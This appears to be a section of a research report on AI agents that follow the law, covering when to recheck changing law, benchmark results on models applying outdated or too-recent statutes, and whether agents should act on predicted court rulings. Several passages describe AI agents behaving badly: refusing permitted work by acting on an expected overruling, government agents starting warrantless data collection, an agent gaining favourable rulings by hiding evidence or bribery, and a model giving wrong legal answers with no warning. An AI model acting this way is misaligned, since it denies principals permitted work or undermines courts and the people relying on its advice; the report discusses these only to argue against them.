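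The comparison is limited because Huber was dealing with states, which have no common legislature. He noted that domestic legal systems can recognise property rights that the owner never visibly exercises. Domestic law may also protect a licence holder from a new condition, through a transitional provision or a rule about vested rights. Because creating a right is distinct from keeping it, the agent has to check local law both on whether its April licence was validly granted and on whether the licence is still valid.

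An instruction from a principal deserves less protection than a licence. If the owner tells the agent in April to install a sound system by August, and the council bans outdoor speakers in June, the agent cannot rely on the instruction having been lawful in April. Similarly, even if a standing order was legal when the minister signed it, each new act a government agent carries out under it is subject to the law in force on the day of that act.

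### Duties that change midway

Some duties apply even when the agent takes no new action. Suppose the law requires cafés to keep booking records for a year, and a privacy statute that takes effect on 1 July requires them to delete such records after thirty days. On 30 June the agent must keep a record that is ninety days old, and on 1 July it must delete that record. If the agent keeps following the old law, it breaks the new one by doing nothing, but if it switches a week early, it destroys records the owner still had to keep.

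OHADAC, a project to harmonise business law in the Caribbean, sets out this division in a draft model law. If an earlier act continues to have effects after the law changes, the old law governs the effects up to the date of the change and the new law governs them afterwards. The draft covers cross-border private disputes, so it applies to an agent's duties only by analogy, but its rule is a sensible default when lawmakers have not provided a transitional one.

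### Rechecking before each consequential step

If the law in force governs each act, an agent cannot rely on a single check of the law for a whole task. On 1 April it can look up L(1 September | 1 April), but that answer may go out of date, as it did for the owner who planned a yellow taxi. On 1 September the agent needs L(1 September | 1 September), so it has to search current sources again.

The agent should check the law again before each consequential step, meaning one that changes someone's legal position or is hard to reverse, such as signing a contract, paying a supplier or deleting a file. It need not do so before reading a supplier's price list. Continuing duties also require checks between steps, because the agent may breach them by leaving things as they are. For the booking records, the agent should put 1 July in its calendar as soon as the privacy statute is published and keep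 watching for further changes.

Applying the law in force is harder for an agent that acts quickly. Kolt and colleagues observe that existing laws were not designed for the small decisions of billions of AI agents. An agent that sets thousands of prices an hour cannot sensibly research the law for each one. It could reuse a result for a limited time, but the limit should depend on how quickly the relevant law can change. A daily check may be enough for statutes that take effect at midnight, but a court can issue an injunction mid-afternoon. A delay of a few hours that would hardly matter for one clerk could lead an agent to make thousands of unlawful transactions.

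Rapid rechecking also has a political drawback. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following AI interprets the law, which would magnify that judge's mistakes and put more pressure on the courts. The more often agents recheck, the sooner a mistaken ruling would spread. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. That seems a better remedy than slower checking, which would also delay agents' response to correct rulings.

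When a recheck shows that the next step has become illegal, the agent should normally stop and tell its principal. But stopping can also cause harm. If a new rule forbids the terrace extension while the builders have a trench open across the pavement, someone has to make the trench safe, and the agent should find out how to do that lawfully. The agent can reduce this problem by scheduling the steps that are hardest to reverse late in the work and checking the law again before each one.

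## Do current models pick the right version of the law?

An agent that rechecks the law before each step can still apply the wrong version. Researchers testing language models on changing statutes have found two ways this happens. A stale model applies law that has since been replaced, usually because the change came after its training cutoff. A model with recency bias applies newer law to an event that older law governs.

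The café agent that files without a noise survey on 2 July is stale, because it should apply L(2 July | 2 July) but applies the law as it stood in January. An auditing agent that reports the 15 June filing as a breach has recency bias, because it should apply L(15 June | 20 September) but applies L(20 September | 20 September).

These errors are opposite, so an instruction to prefer the newest law would help the agent that files but make the agent that audits worse. Changed statutes are not rare, either. Most Thai court decisions in the sample behind *NitiBench+* (2026) cite law that has since changed.

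### Law newer than the model

German tenants used to have to object to a notice of termination by signed letter, but since 1 January 2025 an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote a question about this amendment and 114 others whose answers depend on legal changes made after 1 November 2024. They put the questions to ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose training data end before that date.

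Working from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40 per cent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24 per cent. These figures overstate the models' ability, because many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right, and neither model's reasoning earned full marks on any question. Claude declined to answer 22 times, but ChatGPT never did, so its user would have had no warning that the law had changed. Newer models will have been trained on the 2025 amendments, but they will be out of date on any legislation passed since.

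A model can also fall back on old law when researchers test it directly on the new law. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models predict case outcomes after a statute changes. It covered 31 types of change and found significant limitations in how the models responded. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a set of tests on Taiwanese law, summarizes *LawShift* as showing that the models' reasoning went back to outdated concepts from their training data.

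Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, asked models to recite articles of Chinese statutes as they stood in a given year. The test covers 13 amended versions from 2000 to 2025. Every model Fan and colleagues plotted did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, which they take to be close to the training cutoffs, and worse on earlier and later ones.

That pattern suggests that the two errors have a common cause. If a model defaults to the law current when its training data ended, it will apply outdated law to later events and law that is too recent to earlier ones. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results on old cases.

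### New law applied to old events

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contract, property, marriage, inheritance and other matters. Courts normally still apply the old statutes to disputes about events from before that date. If a court in 2023 rules on a guarantee given in 2016, it needs L(2016 | 2023), which will usually be the old law. But a court may apply the Code to an earlier event where the old law had a gap, or where the Code better protects the parties' rights.

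*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TALD-Bench, a benchmark of this changeover built from 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Half the judgments cite the old statutes and half cite the Code. The model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and has to list the provisions that apply. The answer key is the list of provisions that the court cited.

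For each provision i, let y be the version the court applied and ŷ the version the model chose, with −1 meaning that the provision does not apply. The score for a case is:

(number of provisions where ŷ = y and y ≠ −1) ÷ (number of provisions where y ≠ −1 or ŷ ≠ −1)

Suppose the court applied two articles of the old Contract Law. A model cites the first correctly, gives the Civil Code version of the second, and adds an irrelevant article. One of the three provisions it cites matches the court's, so it scores 33 per cent.

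Few benchmarks account for statute versions. *NitiBench+* audits 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, the model answers cite statutes, but only nine record which version they rely on. The audit also concludes that none of the 53 grades a model on the version, which is hard to reconcile with the TALD-Bench score.

Huang and colleagues tested nine models, with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. To limit cost, they drew 100 cases at random from each half and repeated the draw four times. The last column of the table gives the score on old-law cases after a short reminder about dates, which is explained below.

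| Model | New-law cases (%) | Old-law cases (%) | Old-law cases with reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 13.5 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6 | 9.2 | 39.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.7 | 8.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0 | 14.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8 | 2.8 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76.5 | 2.0 | 35.0 |
| LegalOne-8B | 80.0 | 9.3 | 28.0 |

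All nine models scored above 70 per cent on new-law cases and below 25 per cent on old-law cases. A program that always applied the right articles of the Code, regardless of when the events took place, would score 100 per cent on new-law cases and zero on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to those scores. The standard errors are at most three percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between new-law and old-law scores.

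The models' errors show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues sorted them by type and weighted them so that cases requiring many provisions would not dominate. Applying the Code where the old law governed accounted for between 69 and 94 per cent of each model's weighted errors. Applying the old law where the Code governed never accounted for more than 14 per cent.

Huang and colleagues later ran the same test on two newer model families, GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort had the best old-law score, 41.0 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent on new-law cases. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 28 and 32 per cent on old-law cases, depending on the effort setting, which is much better than Opus 4.6. Every model still did better on new-law cases.

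Part of the improvement may come from models citing old statutes more often, rather than judging better when they apply. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 2.9 per cent on old-law cases and 80.3 per cent on new-law cases. At its second-highest effort setting, it scored 36.0 and 61.4 per cent. Citing old statutes more often could by itself raise the first score and lower the second.

The answer key is also imperfect, because it records what courts cited, and a court can cite the wrong version or leave out a provision. Two legally trained team members checked about 1 per cent of the processed judgments, but only to see whether the software had extracted the text properly. Courts would have to make a great many errors to produce a gap this wide, though errors in the key could shift the results by a few points in either direction.

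Models show a similar gap on Korean legal questions. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) varies both the date of an illegal act and the date of the trial, so it comes closest to the notation L(a | e). The model reads a summary of a real judgment and a description of how the law later changed or had already changed. It then picks which of four combinations of act date and trial date would lead to the same result. Of the 100 questions, 44 concern statutes that the Constitutional Court struck down, 48 concern changes in precedent and 8 concern amendments.

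With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 answered 60.0 per cent of questions correctly when the new law governed, but only 5.3 per cent when the earlier law did. Random guessing would have scored 25 per cent, so the model favoured wrong answers on the earlier-law questions rather than choosing at random. High reasoning effort raised the figures to 76.7 and 49.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash had a much smaller gap even at low effort, scoring 82.0 and 72.0 per cent. The test is small and leaves out disputed cases, and every question includes the fact that the law changed, which a lawyer's question often will not.

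### Whether the models lack the knowledge

A model might fail the old-law cases because it never learned the old statutes. Huang and colleagues checked this with two quizzes. In each of the first quiz's 50 questions, the model reads a provision and decides whether it comes from the Code or the earlier statute. One example is a rule that lets a dead child's descendants inherit in the child's place. The Code extends this rule to the children of a dead brother or sister, but the old Succession Law did not. The models scored between 88 and 100 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

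The second quiz has 16 questions on the rules for choosing between old and new law, such as which law governs a dispute that arose entirely before 2021. All the models scored above 80 per cent, but they mostly failed to apply the rules to a case.

That conclusion holds for a famous reform with one old law and one new one, but it may not extend to a statute amended many times. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks about time in Chinese law. Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on had the best overall score, 84.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash also did best at naming the version of a statute in force on a given day, but scored only 60.6 per cent.

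In about 85 per cent of those errors, the model named the right statute but the wrong version. Some of these may be formatting errors, because GPT-5.4 often left out the version label, such as "2009 Amendment", and the test treats an answer without a label as the original statute. The models did far better when Li and colleagues gave them a named version and asked whether it was in force on a given date. With reasoning on, the two best models got 92.9 per cent of those questions right. Checking a version is evidently easier for them than recalling one, which is a good reason to supply the versions from an outside source.

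General reasoning ability did not predict success on TALD-Bench either. Huang and colleagues compared models' old-law scores with their published scores on three tests of science, academic knowledge and programming. The rank correlations were 0.15, 0.16 and 0.19, where 1 means that two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relation. More reasoning lowered some models' scores. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B scored 29.2 per cent on old-law cases, higher than all nine models in the table, while its reasoning version scored 2.0 per cent.

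A reminder to pay attention to the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity raised every model's old-law score, as the table shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.5 to 47.4 per cent. The reminder did not state any rule about which law applies. A longer hint, which added a summary of the rule against retroactivity and its exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B's score from 38.6 to 51.2 per cent but barely changed Qwen3-235B's.

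With the reminder, the correlations with general reasoning rose to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.70. Huang and colleagues infer that the models have the ability but do not use it by default, because they choose the Code before considering the dates. The correlations are rough because they are based on at most 13 model settings.

Huang and colleagues ran four models on their own machines and measured how evenly each model spread its probability over possible next words whenever its reasoning mentioned a statute or its period of effect. The spread widened with the hints. In Qwen3-30B, it rose from 0.315 to 0.462 under the longer hint, while the old-law score rose from 2 to 45 per cent. The models became less certain and more often right. This fits the idea that they had been settling on the Code too soon, though a wider spread does not prove that a model compared the two laws.

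Huang and colleagues tested the hints only on old-law cases, and a reminder that pushed a model towards old statutes in every case would raise those scores too. Before putting such a reminder into an agent's instructions, a developer would have to check that it doesn't make the agent less accurate on new-law cases.

A reminder to think about dates also can't give a model knowledge of amendments passed after its training ended. It can help the model make better use of an old statute it learned in training, but the model has to look up later amendments.

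### Looking the law up by date

Prior and colleagues compared web search, the obvious remedy, with a stricter one. Their system finds the date of the facts in the question and discards every version of a statute that was not in force on that date. It then selects the relevant sections from the remaining versions and gives their full text to the model. One variant selects sections by similarity of wording, and the other has the model choose them from the statute's table of contents.

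The test covered the 115 questions about recent amendments and 197 questions where the older law governs. In one of the 197, a police officer orders a blood test for a drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time, but an amendment of August 2017 would have allowed it. Another 84 of the 197 require several provisions. In one, an auditor's careless report of March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but under the current cap of €1.5 million the company could recover its whole loss.

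The table shows how often each model reached the right outcome on the recent amendments and on the 113 older questions that involve a single provision.

| Model | Questions | From memory (%) | Web search (%) | Filtered by date, chosen by contents (%) | Filtered by date, chosen by similarity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Recent amendments | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Recent amendments | 24 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
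| ChatGPT-5.2 | Older law governs | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older law governs | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Older law governs | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |

Filtering by date worked better than web search for every model and reduced both kinds of error. The method used to select the sections made little difference. DeepSeek gained least, so a model given the right text may still reason poorly from it. Models did somewhat worse on questions with several provisions, but only one of the drops was statistically significant.

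When Prior and colleagues divided the older-law questions at 30 October 2014, models using web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the earlier group. They found no significant gap in the other settings and call their evidence for recency bias mixed. They compared older events with more recent ones, whereas Huang and colleagues, in TALD-Bench, compared cases under the old law with cases under the new. A model could therefore apply current law equally often to events of 2010 and 2018 and show no gap on the German test.

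It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the date filter and how much from having a statute to read. Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some questions and report a substantial drop in accuracy, but give no figures. Gemini models also wrote the questions and graded the answers. Lawyers and law students kept only 312 of the 697 generated questions, and a legal expert's grades for 192 answers closely matched the automatic ones.

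Fan and colleagues trained a search agent, LegalSearch-R1, to take dates into account. It can search the web and a database of 16 Chinese statutes that records when each version was in force. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without prescribing how to reach them. After training, the agent included explicit dates in 502 of its searches on the main test, while comparable search agents did so in 97 to 227 of theirs.

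In one of its cases, an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, a notarised will conflicted with a recorded one. The agent found on the web that the Civil Code had changed the priority of notarised wills in 2021. It then retrieved the old Inheritance Law, under which a recording could not override a notarised will, and reached the correct answer. Models without the date filter applied the Code and got the opposite result.

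LegalSearch-R1, an agent that can look up legal texts, scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text when reciting articles as they stood in a given year. The next best, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.3, but it had to recite from memory. Across all seven main tasks, the agent's lead was much smaller, at 55.9 against 50.6. On predicting prison terms, both scored 13.3 per cent. That task requires finding the right version of the law, but most of the difficulty is in other parts of the task.

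A date filter also works only if somebody gives it the right date. The German questions state the date of the facts, and Fan and colleagues include the year in the question, but real disputes have several dates. Suppose two Chinese companies signed a contract in 2019 and one delivered faulty goods in 2022. Under the Supreme People's Court's transitional rules, the Code governs disputes about performance that happened after the Code took effect. A system that filtered by the date of the contract would retrieve the old Contract Law and get the case wrong. Huang and colleagues make this point about date-filtered search in general, and add that it cannot handle the exceptions that apply newer law to earlier events. A backdated repeal would cause the same problem unless the archive is bitemporal.

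An agent deciding how to act can get the date from the clock, but it is harder to ensure that the legal archive includes amendments made as recently as yesterday.

### Agents that act while the law changes

In all of these tests, the model answers a legal question about written facts with an opinion, a list of provisions or the text of an article. A law-following AI would have to notice a change in the law partway through its own work, without anyone asking it a legal question.

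There seems to be no published test of an agent acting while the law changes, though one may exist, since work on agents appears so quickly. The nearest legal test is *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how often agents break EU law when given ordinary, harmless requests. It has no multi-step tasks, so the law cannot change partway through one. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) raises the question of whether an agent's stored memories and learned skills still comply after a jurisdiction updates its rules, and treats this problem as harder than the fixed safety tests that agents already do badly on.

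Outside law, *AdaExploreBench* (2026) puts agents in environments with hidden rules that change without announcement. An agent has to realise from its worsening results that what it learned earlier no longer holds. GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9 per cent on the benchmark's accuracy measure. When the researchers kept the rules fixed, or gave the agents enough evidence to work them out, average performance improved by close to ten per cent. Legislatures publish their changes, so an agent should find changes in the law easier to detect, provided that it checks for them. But breaking a new by-law may have no bad result for weeks, until an inspector visits, and an agent that waits for signs of trouble would keep breaking it.

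A proper test could give an agent the café's terrace project and, halfway through, publish a by-law that takes effect a few weeks later. The graders would record what the agent does before and after the effective date, and mark it down for complying too early or missing the change. At the end, they could ask the agent to audit its first filing, to see whether it judges that filing by the new by-law.

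## Predicting how a later court will rule

An agent can have the right version of a by-law and still not know what it requires. Suppose a by-law bans "open flames" on café terraces, and a café's agent wants to order gas heaters that burn behind a glass tube. The wording does not settle whether these heaters count as open flames, and no court has ruled on it, so a judge will have to decide if a neighbour sues.

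O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two ways for a law-following AI to handle such a case. It could rely on its own reading of the legal materials, but they worry that this might lead to radically unorthodox conclusions, and that agents acting on those conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal order. It could instead predict how a court would probably decide and act on that prediction, an option they call more intuitively appealing.

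### Why ask what a court would do

The main reason given for having an AI defer to a predicted ruling is that courts, unlike an AI, have authority to settle legal disputes. Deferring ties the AI's decisions to an existing human institution. Most American lawyers accept that it is the courts' job to say what the law is, although some scholars think the president and Congress may interpret the Constitution for themselves.

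O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow the law or merely rationalising what it was going to do anyway. Predictions help a little with this, because an auditor can compare an agent's forecasts with the rulings that follow. But if the agent reports only that the heaters are 62 per cent likely to be illegal, the café owner can't tell which step of its reasoning to challenge. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues call predicting judgments a crucial task for law-following AI, but add that legal systems also depend on explanations.

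The most important limit is that many legal rules never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues have in mind rules that bind the executive branch but that nobody is in a position to sue over. For example, the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the American president to consult Congress, where possible, before sending troops into hostilities. Courts have generally dismissed lawsuits under it without deciding whether the president complied. An AI agent helping the government plan a deployment would therefore put the chance of a court finding a violation close to zero, whatever the president does.

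The agent could instead ask what a court would decide if it agreed to hear the case. That is a better question, but there are few rulings to base a prediction on. So the method works worst for some of the government agents that matter most to the proposal, and they will have to read the law themselves or ask a lawyer.

### What the prediction may not count

An agent can also make a favourable ruling more likely by dishonest means. O'Keefe and colleagues say an agent should not be able to count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury or persuading the president to grant it a pardon. These acts might change the outcome of a case, but not whether the conduct was legal.

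Suppose the supplier warned the café owner by email that the glass tubes often crack. With the email in evidence, the owner would have an 80 per cent chance of losing the neighbour's lawsuit. If she deletes it, the chance falls to 30 per cent, but the heaters are no less illegal. The agent should therefore predict the ruling of an honest court that knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

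O'Keefe and colleagues base their approach on a practice of American federal judges. Federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states, and since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) they have had to decide them under state law. When the state's decisions are inconclusive, the federal judge makes an "Erie guess", an estimate of how the state's highest court would rule. It would clearly be improper for the judge to base that guess on how easily the state court's swing judge could be bribed, and O'Keefe and colleagues want similar limits on an AI agent's predictions.

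Bribery is an easy case, but it is harder to say whether an agent may consider who the judges are when predicting a ruling. In 1976 a federal judge in Iowa predicted that the state's supreme court would not apply a statute because a majority of its current members had criticised it in earlier opinions. *Predicated Predictions* (Clerkin, 2021) reports an objection from the law professor Michael Dorf, who argues that this method makes the law look like the personal preferences of whoever is on the bench.

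AI systems could do the same thing far more thoroughly. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court filings, oral arguments and decisions, from which it learned each justice's leanings. For the term that began in October 2024, it correctly predicted 82 per cent of case outcomes and 74 per cent of individual votes. The leading collection of human forecasts correctly predicted 76 per cent of outcomes and 80 per cent of votes. Stiglitz cautions that one term is a small sample.

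When a café owner asks about her chances in a lawsuit, the agent should give her the most accurate forecast it can, using what it knows about the judge. When the agent decides whether an act is legal, it should ignore what it knows about the judge, because otherwise the same heaters could become illegal when the court assigns the case to a different judge. Ignoring this information will make the forecast less accurate, but a developer who doesn't accept that will build an agent whose view of the law changes with every judicial appointment.

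### Holmes's theory and Hart's objections

The idea that law is a matter of prediction goes back to Holmes's lecture *The Path of the Law* (1897), which describes what lawyers do for their clients. People pay for legal advice because judges control the use of public force, and they want to know when it will be used against them. A lawyer leaves out the fact that his client wore a white hat because he foresees that the court will act the same way regardless.

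Holmes therefore defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious". For him, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer if they do or omit certain things. A duty to keep a contract, for instance, means only that you must pay damages if you break it. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He used the figure of the bad man to help students separate law from morality.

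O'Keefe and colleagues borrow Holmes's idea of law as a prediction of what courts will do "in fact", but they don't adopt the perspective of his "bad man", who cares about the law only to avoid penalties. They compare AI henchmen to him. Excluding rulings such as a bribed judge's from the prediction also departs from Holmes, because those rulings are still things that courts do in fact.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the standard criticisms in *The Concept of Law* (1961), chiefly in the chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*. One concerns people who escape punishment. Suppose a man has a duty to report for military service but has fled the country or bribed the court. It makes sense to say that he has the duty and that nobody will ever punish him. This would be a contradiction if having a duty simply meant being likely to suffer for disobedience.

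Hart's deeper objection is that judges treat law as a reason for their decisions, not as a prediction of them. A judge who fines a café for using open flames, for example, imposes the fine because the by-law forbids them. If law were only a prediction of what courts will do, a judge on the highest court who wanted to find out the law would have to predict her own decision. She could not do that until she had made it, so the theory could not help her decide.

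Hart also compared courts to the scorer in a game. The scorer's decision is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply the scoring rule and can get it wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, it would be a different game. An agent that treats every predicted ruling as the law confuses a final decision with a correct one, so it cannot recognise when a court has made a mistake.

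O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction theory faces substantial criticism. They answer that even if the theory is wrong about what law is, people may still be justified in using predictions to decide how to act when the law is uncertain. This seems right, since a doctor can rely on a blood test without believing that the test result is the disease. On this view, a predicted ruling is evidence about the law, and the agent should give it less weight when there is better evidence, such as a binding decision on the same question.

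### Rulings that apply to earlier acts

Prediction also moves the evaluation date into the future. If the agent tries to predict the highest court's ruling on the heaters when it orders them in 2026, and the court rules in 2029, the agent was estimating L(2026 | 2029). A statute passed in between would usually not change L(2026 | 2029), but a judicial ruling often would, because rulings normally apply to earlier acts as well.

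In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that once it has applied a rule of federal law to the parties before it, all courts must apply that rule in every case still open, even to events before the ruling. The dispute followed the Court's 1989 decision that a state may not tax the pensions of retired federal employees while exempting those of its own retirees. Virginia's courts had refused to apply that decision when federal retirees sought refunds of tax they had paid in earlier years.

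In the 1980s English banks and local councils made contracts to exchange interest payments, and both sides believed the contracts were valid. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the highest British court, held that councils had no power to make them. In *Kleinwort Benson v. Lincoln City Council* (1998), one of the banks sought its money back, arguing that it had paid by mistake. The councils replied that the bank had made no mistake, because it had acted on the settled view of the law at the time.

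The judges ruled for the bank by three votes to two. Lord Goff, in the majority, accepted that judges develop the law, but he held that their rulings inevitably apply to past transactions. Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, argued that someone who correctly follows the law as it stands on the day of payment is not mistaken that day. In this report's notation, Lord Browne-Wilkinson tested for a mistake using L(payment | payment), while the majority used the law for that day as understood after the later ruling.

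Rulings apply to the past for a practical reason. A court rules on a dispute about something that has already happened, so if the ruling governed only the future, the person who persuaded the court to make it would gain nothing. Courts that strike down statutes sometimes have more choice about the date from which the ruling applies.

Criminal law limits when a court can apply a new reading of a statute to past conduct. In 1960 two Black students sat at a lunch counter in Columbia, South Carolina, and stayed after the manager asked them to leave. A state statute made it a crime to enter someone's property after receiving notice not to, but the students had received none before they went in. The state's supreme court upheld their convictions by reading the statute to cover staying as well as entering. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed the convictions. Nobody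 could have foreseen the new reading from the statute or earlier decisions, so applying it to the students was as unfair as applying a retroactive criminal statute.

The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995). English law had long held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, but judges had been adding exceptions for decades. The applicant raped his wife in September 1990. The following year, the English courts abolished the immunity in another man's case, and a jury convicted the applicant. The European court found no breach of the ban on retroactive punishment because the earlier decisions had made the change reasonably foreseeable. It added that the immunity was incompatible with respect for human dignity.

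Under these cases, an agent's accurate forecast could hurt its principal in court. The European court accepts that a person may need legal advice to foresee how a law applies. If an agent tells its principal that a court will probably extend a criminal statute to cover his plans, a prosecutor could use that advice to show that the change was foreseeable. This argument seems to be untested, and a court might well prefer a standard that does not depend on the quality of the defendant's software. But the risk is a reason for the agent to pass on a serious warning about criminal liability, even when current precedent favors the principal.

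### May an agent act on an overruling it expects?

So far the agent has had no precedent to follow. The case is harder when a court has already decided the question and the agent expects a later court to overrule that decision.

American lower courts may not act on such an expectation when the precedent comes from the US Supreme Court. In 1953 the Supreme Court held that investors could not sign away their right to sue brokers in court under the Securities Act. By the late 1980s its other decisions had come to favour private arbitration much more, and a federal appeals court declined to follow the 1953 decision as obsolete. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), as the appeals court had predicted, but criticised the appeals court for acting on the prediction. A lower court must follow a precedent that directly controls the case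 and leave the overruling to the Supreme Court.

*Agostini v. Felton* (1997) repeated the rule when the change was even easier to foresee. In 1985 the Supreme Court had barred New York City from sending public school teachers into religious schools to give remedial lessons. By 1994 five of the nine justices had written that the decision was wrong or should be reconsidered. The city asked a trial court to lift the order enforcing the ban, but the court refused because the precedent still stood. The Supreme Court then overruled the precedent, but held that the trial court had been right to wait. While the ban stood, the city spent more than $100 million on alternatives such as mobile classrooms and computer lessons.

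Federal judges have more freedom with state precedents. Clerkin searched for every case since *Erie* in which a federal court predicted that a state's highest court would depart from its own earlier decision, and found 97. State courts later agreed with 46 predictions, rejected 21, and had not yet decided the other 30. The success rate is 69 per cent if the undecided cases turn out like the decided ones, or 47 per cent if they count as failures. Clerkin uses the lower figure for most of his analysis because these predictions are meant to help federal and state courts reach the same result.

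Both rates seem low, given that judges presumably made these predictions only when they thought a change especially likely. On the stricter count, judges were right 57 per cent of the time when they relied on the age of the precedent, 55 per cent when they relied on later holdings of the same court, and 49 per cent when they relied on the most popular argument, that nearly every other state had changed its law. Judges who gave more arguments were not right more often. The samples are small, so a few new rulings could change the order.

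State courts took about eight years on average to confirm or reject a prediction, so it is hard to tell whether a prediction was right when the judge made it. In 1973 a federal trial court predicted that Ohio would stop letting an injured person's own carelessness defeat certain claims about railway crossings. An appeals court disagreed. Ohio's supreme court abandoned the doctrine ten years later, but only after the legislature had replaced it by statute. The appeals court may therefore have been right about Ohio law as it stood in 1973, even though the change the trial court predicted eventually happened.

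For this reason an Erie guess is supposed to be about how the state's highest court would rule now. An agent should likewise ask how the highest court would rule if it heard the case today, which keeps the evaluation date at the action date. If it asked how the court will rule in 2034, it would also have to account for future elections and appointments, and perhaps for courts set up by a different regime.

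The different rules for federal and state precedents make sense because of who can correct a mistake. If a lower federal court follows an outdated Supreme Court precedent, the losing party can ask the Supreme Court to overrule it. No state court can review a federal judgment, so a party who loses in federal court under an outdated state precedent can't ask the state's highest court to change it. The federal court predicts the change to make up for the lack of an appeal. Many states also let federal judges send the question to the state's highest court, so they don't have to guess.

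Even so, the practice has critics. According to Clerkin, the law professor Bradford Clark argues that the Constitution gives federal courts no power to make state law, and that a federal court makes state law when it applies a rule the state has not adopted. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Rein in Federal Courts’ “Erie Guessing”* (2025), announced a brief against two appeals court decisions that, in its view, imposed duties on Uber based on predictions instead of precedent. The foundation is an advocacy group arguing for one side, but it makes the same complaint as Clark.

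That complaint is stronger against an AI agent, which has no judicial power. Nor can the lack of an appeal justify prediction by the agent, because an ordinary court can review what it did if somebody sues. The rule for lower federal courts is therefore the better model. The agent should follow a binding precedent until a court with the power to overrule it does so, and use prediction where no precedent settles the question. This fits the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, who describe the Erie guess as a method for cases where the existing decisions are inconclusive.

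The rule matters most when the precedent forbids something. Suppose the highest court has held that police need a warrant to obtain a suspect's location data, and President Palmer, the would-be dictator in O'Keefe and colleagues' scenario, appoints three judges who are known to disagree. If government agents acted on the expected overruling, they could start collecting the data without warrants the day the judges took their seats, before anyone had argued a case. Palmer would get warrantless collection merely by appointing judges, just as the mayor gets a terrace ban merely by announcing one.

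When the precedent permits an act but the agent expects a court to forbid it, caution is less of a burden, because the owner can choose electric heaters. The agent should tell her about the likely overruling and let her decide. It should not refuse on the ground that the heaters are illegal, because the precedent still permits them.

One objection is that strict obedience to precedent would leave old mistakes in place, because courts can overrule a decision only if somebody brings them a case. Stiglitz raises a similar worry about accurate forecasts in general, since parties who expect to lose tend to settle, and the lawsuits most likely to lose under current law include those that could change it. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. But people can bring test cases, and in many legal systems they can ask a court to declare their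 rights before they act. An agent can prepare such a case for its principal without first breaking the precedent.

### A worked example

Suppose the highest court did rule years ago that glass-tube heaters are not open flames. The café's agent thinks the decision is out of date. It estimates a 5 per cent chance that someone will litigate the point if the café installs the heaters. If someone does, it estimates a 55 per cent chance that the highest court will eventually overrule the decision and penalise the café. The figures are invented for illustration and ignore the cost of going to court.

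The agent's decision depends on what its developer has told it to follow:

| What the agent follows | What it considers | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | The heaters are legal today | Orders them |
| The predicted ruling | A 55% chance of losing if someone sues | Refuses |
| The predicted sanction | 5% × 55% = a 2.75% chance of a penalty | Depends on the sums involved |

Suppose the heaters would bring in €3,000 and the penalty would be €40,000. The expected penalty is 2.75 per cent of €40,000, or €1,100, so an agent that bases its decision on the predicted sanction will order the heaters. If the penalty were €200,000, the expected penalty would be €5,500 and the agent would refuse, although the law and the chance of an overruling are the same.

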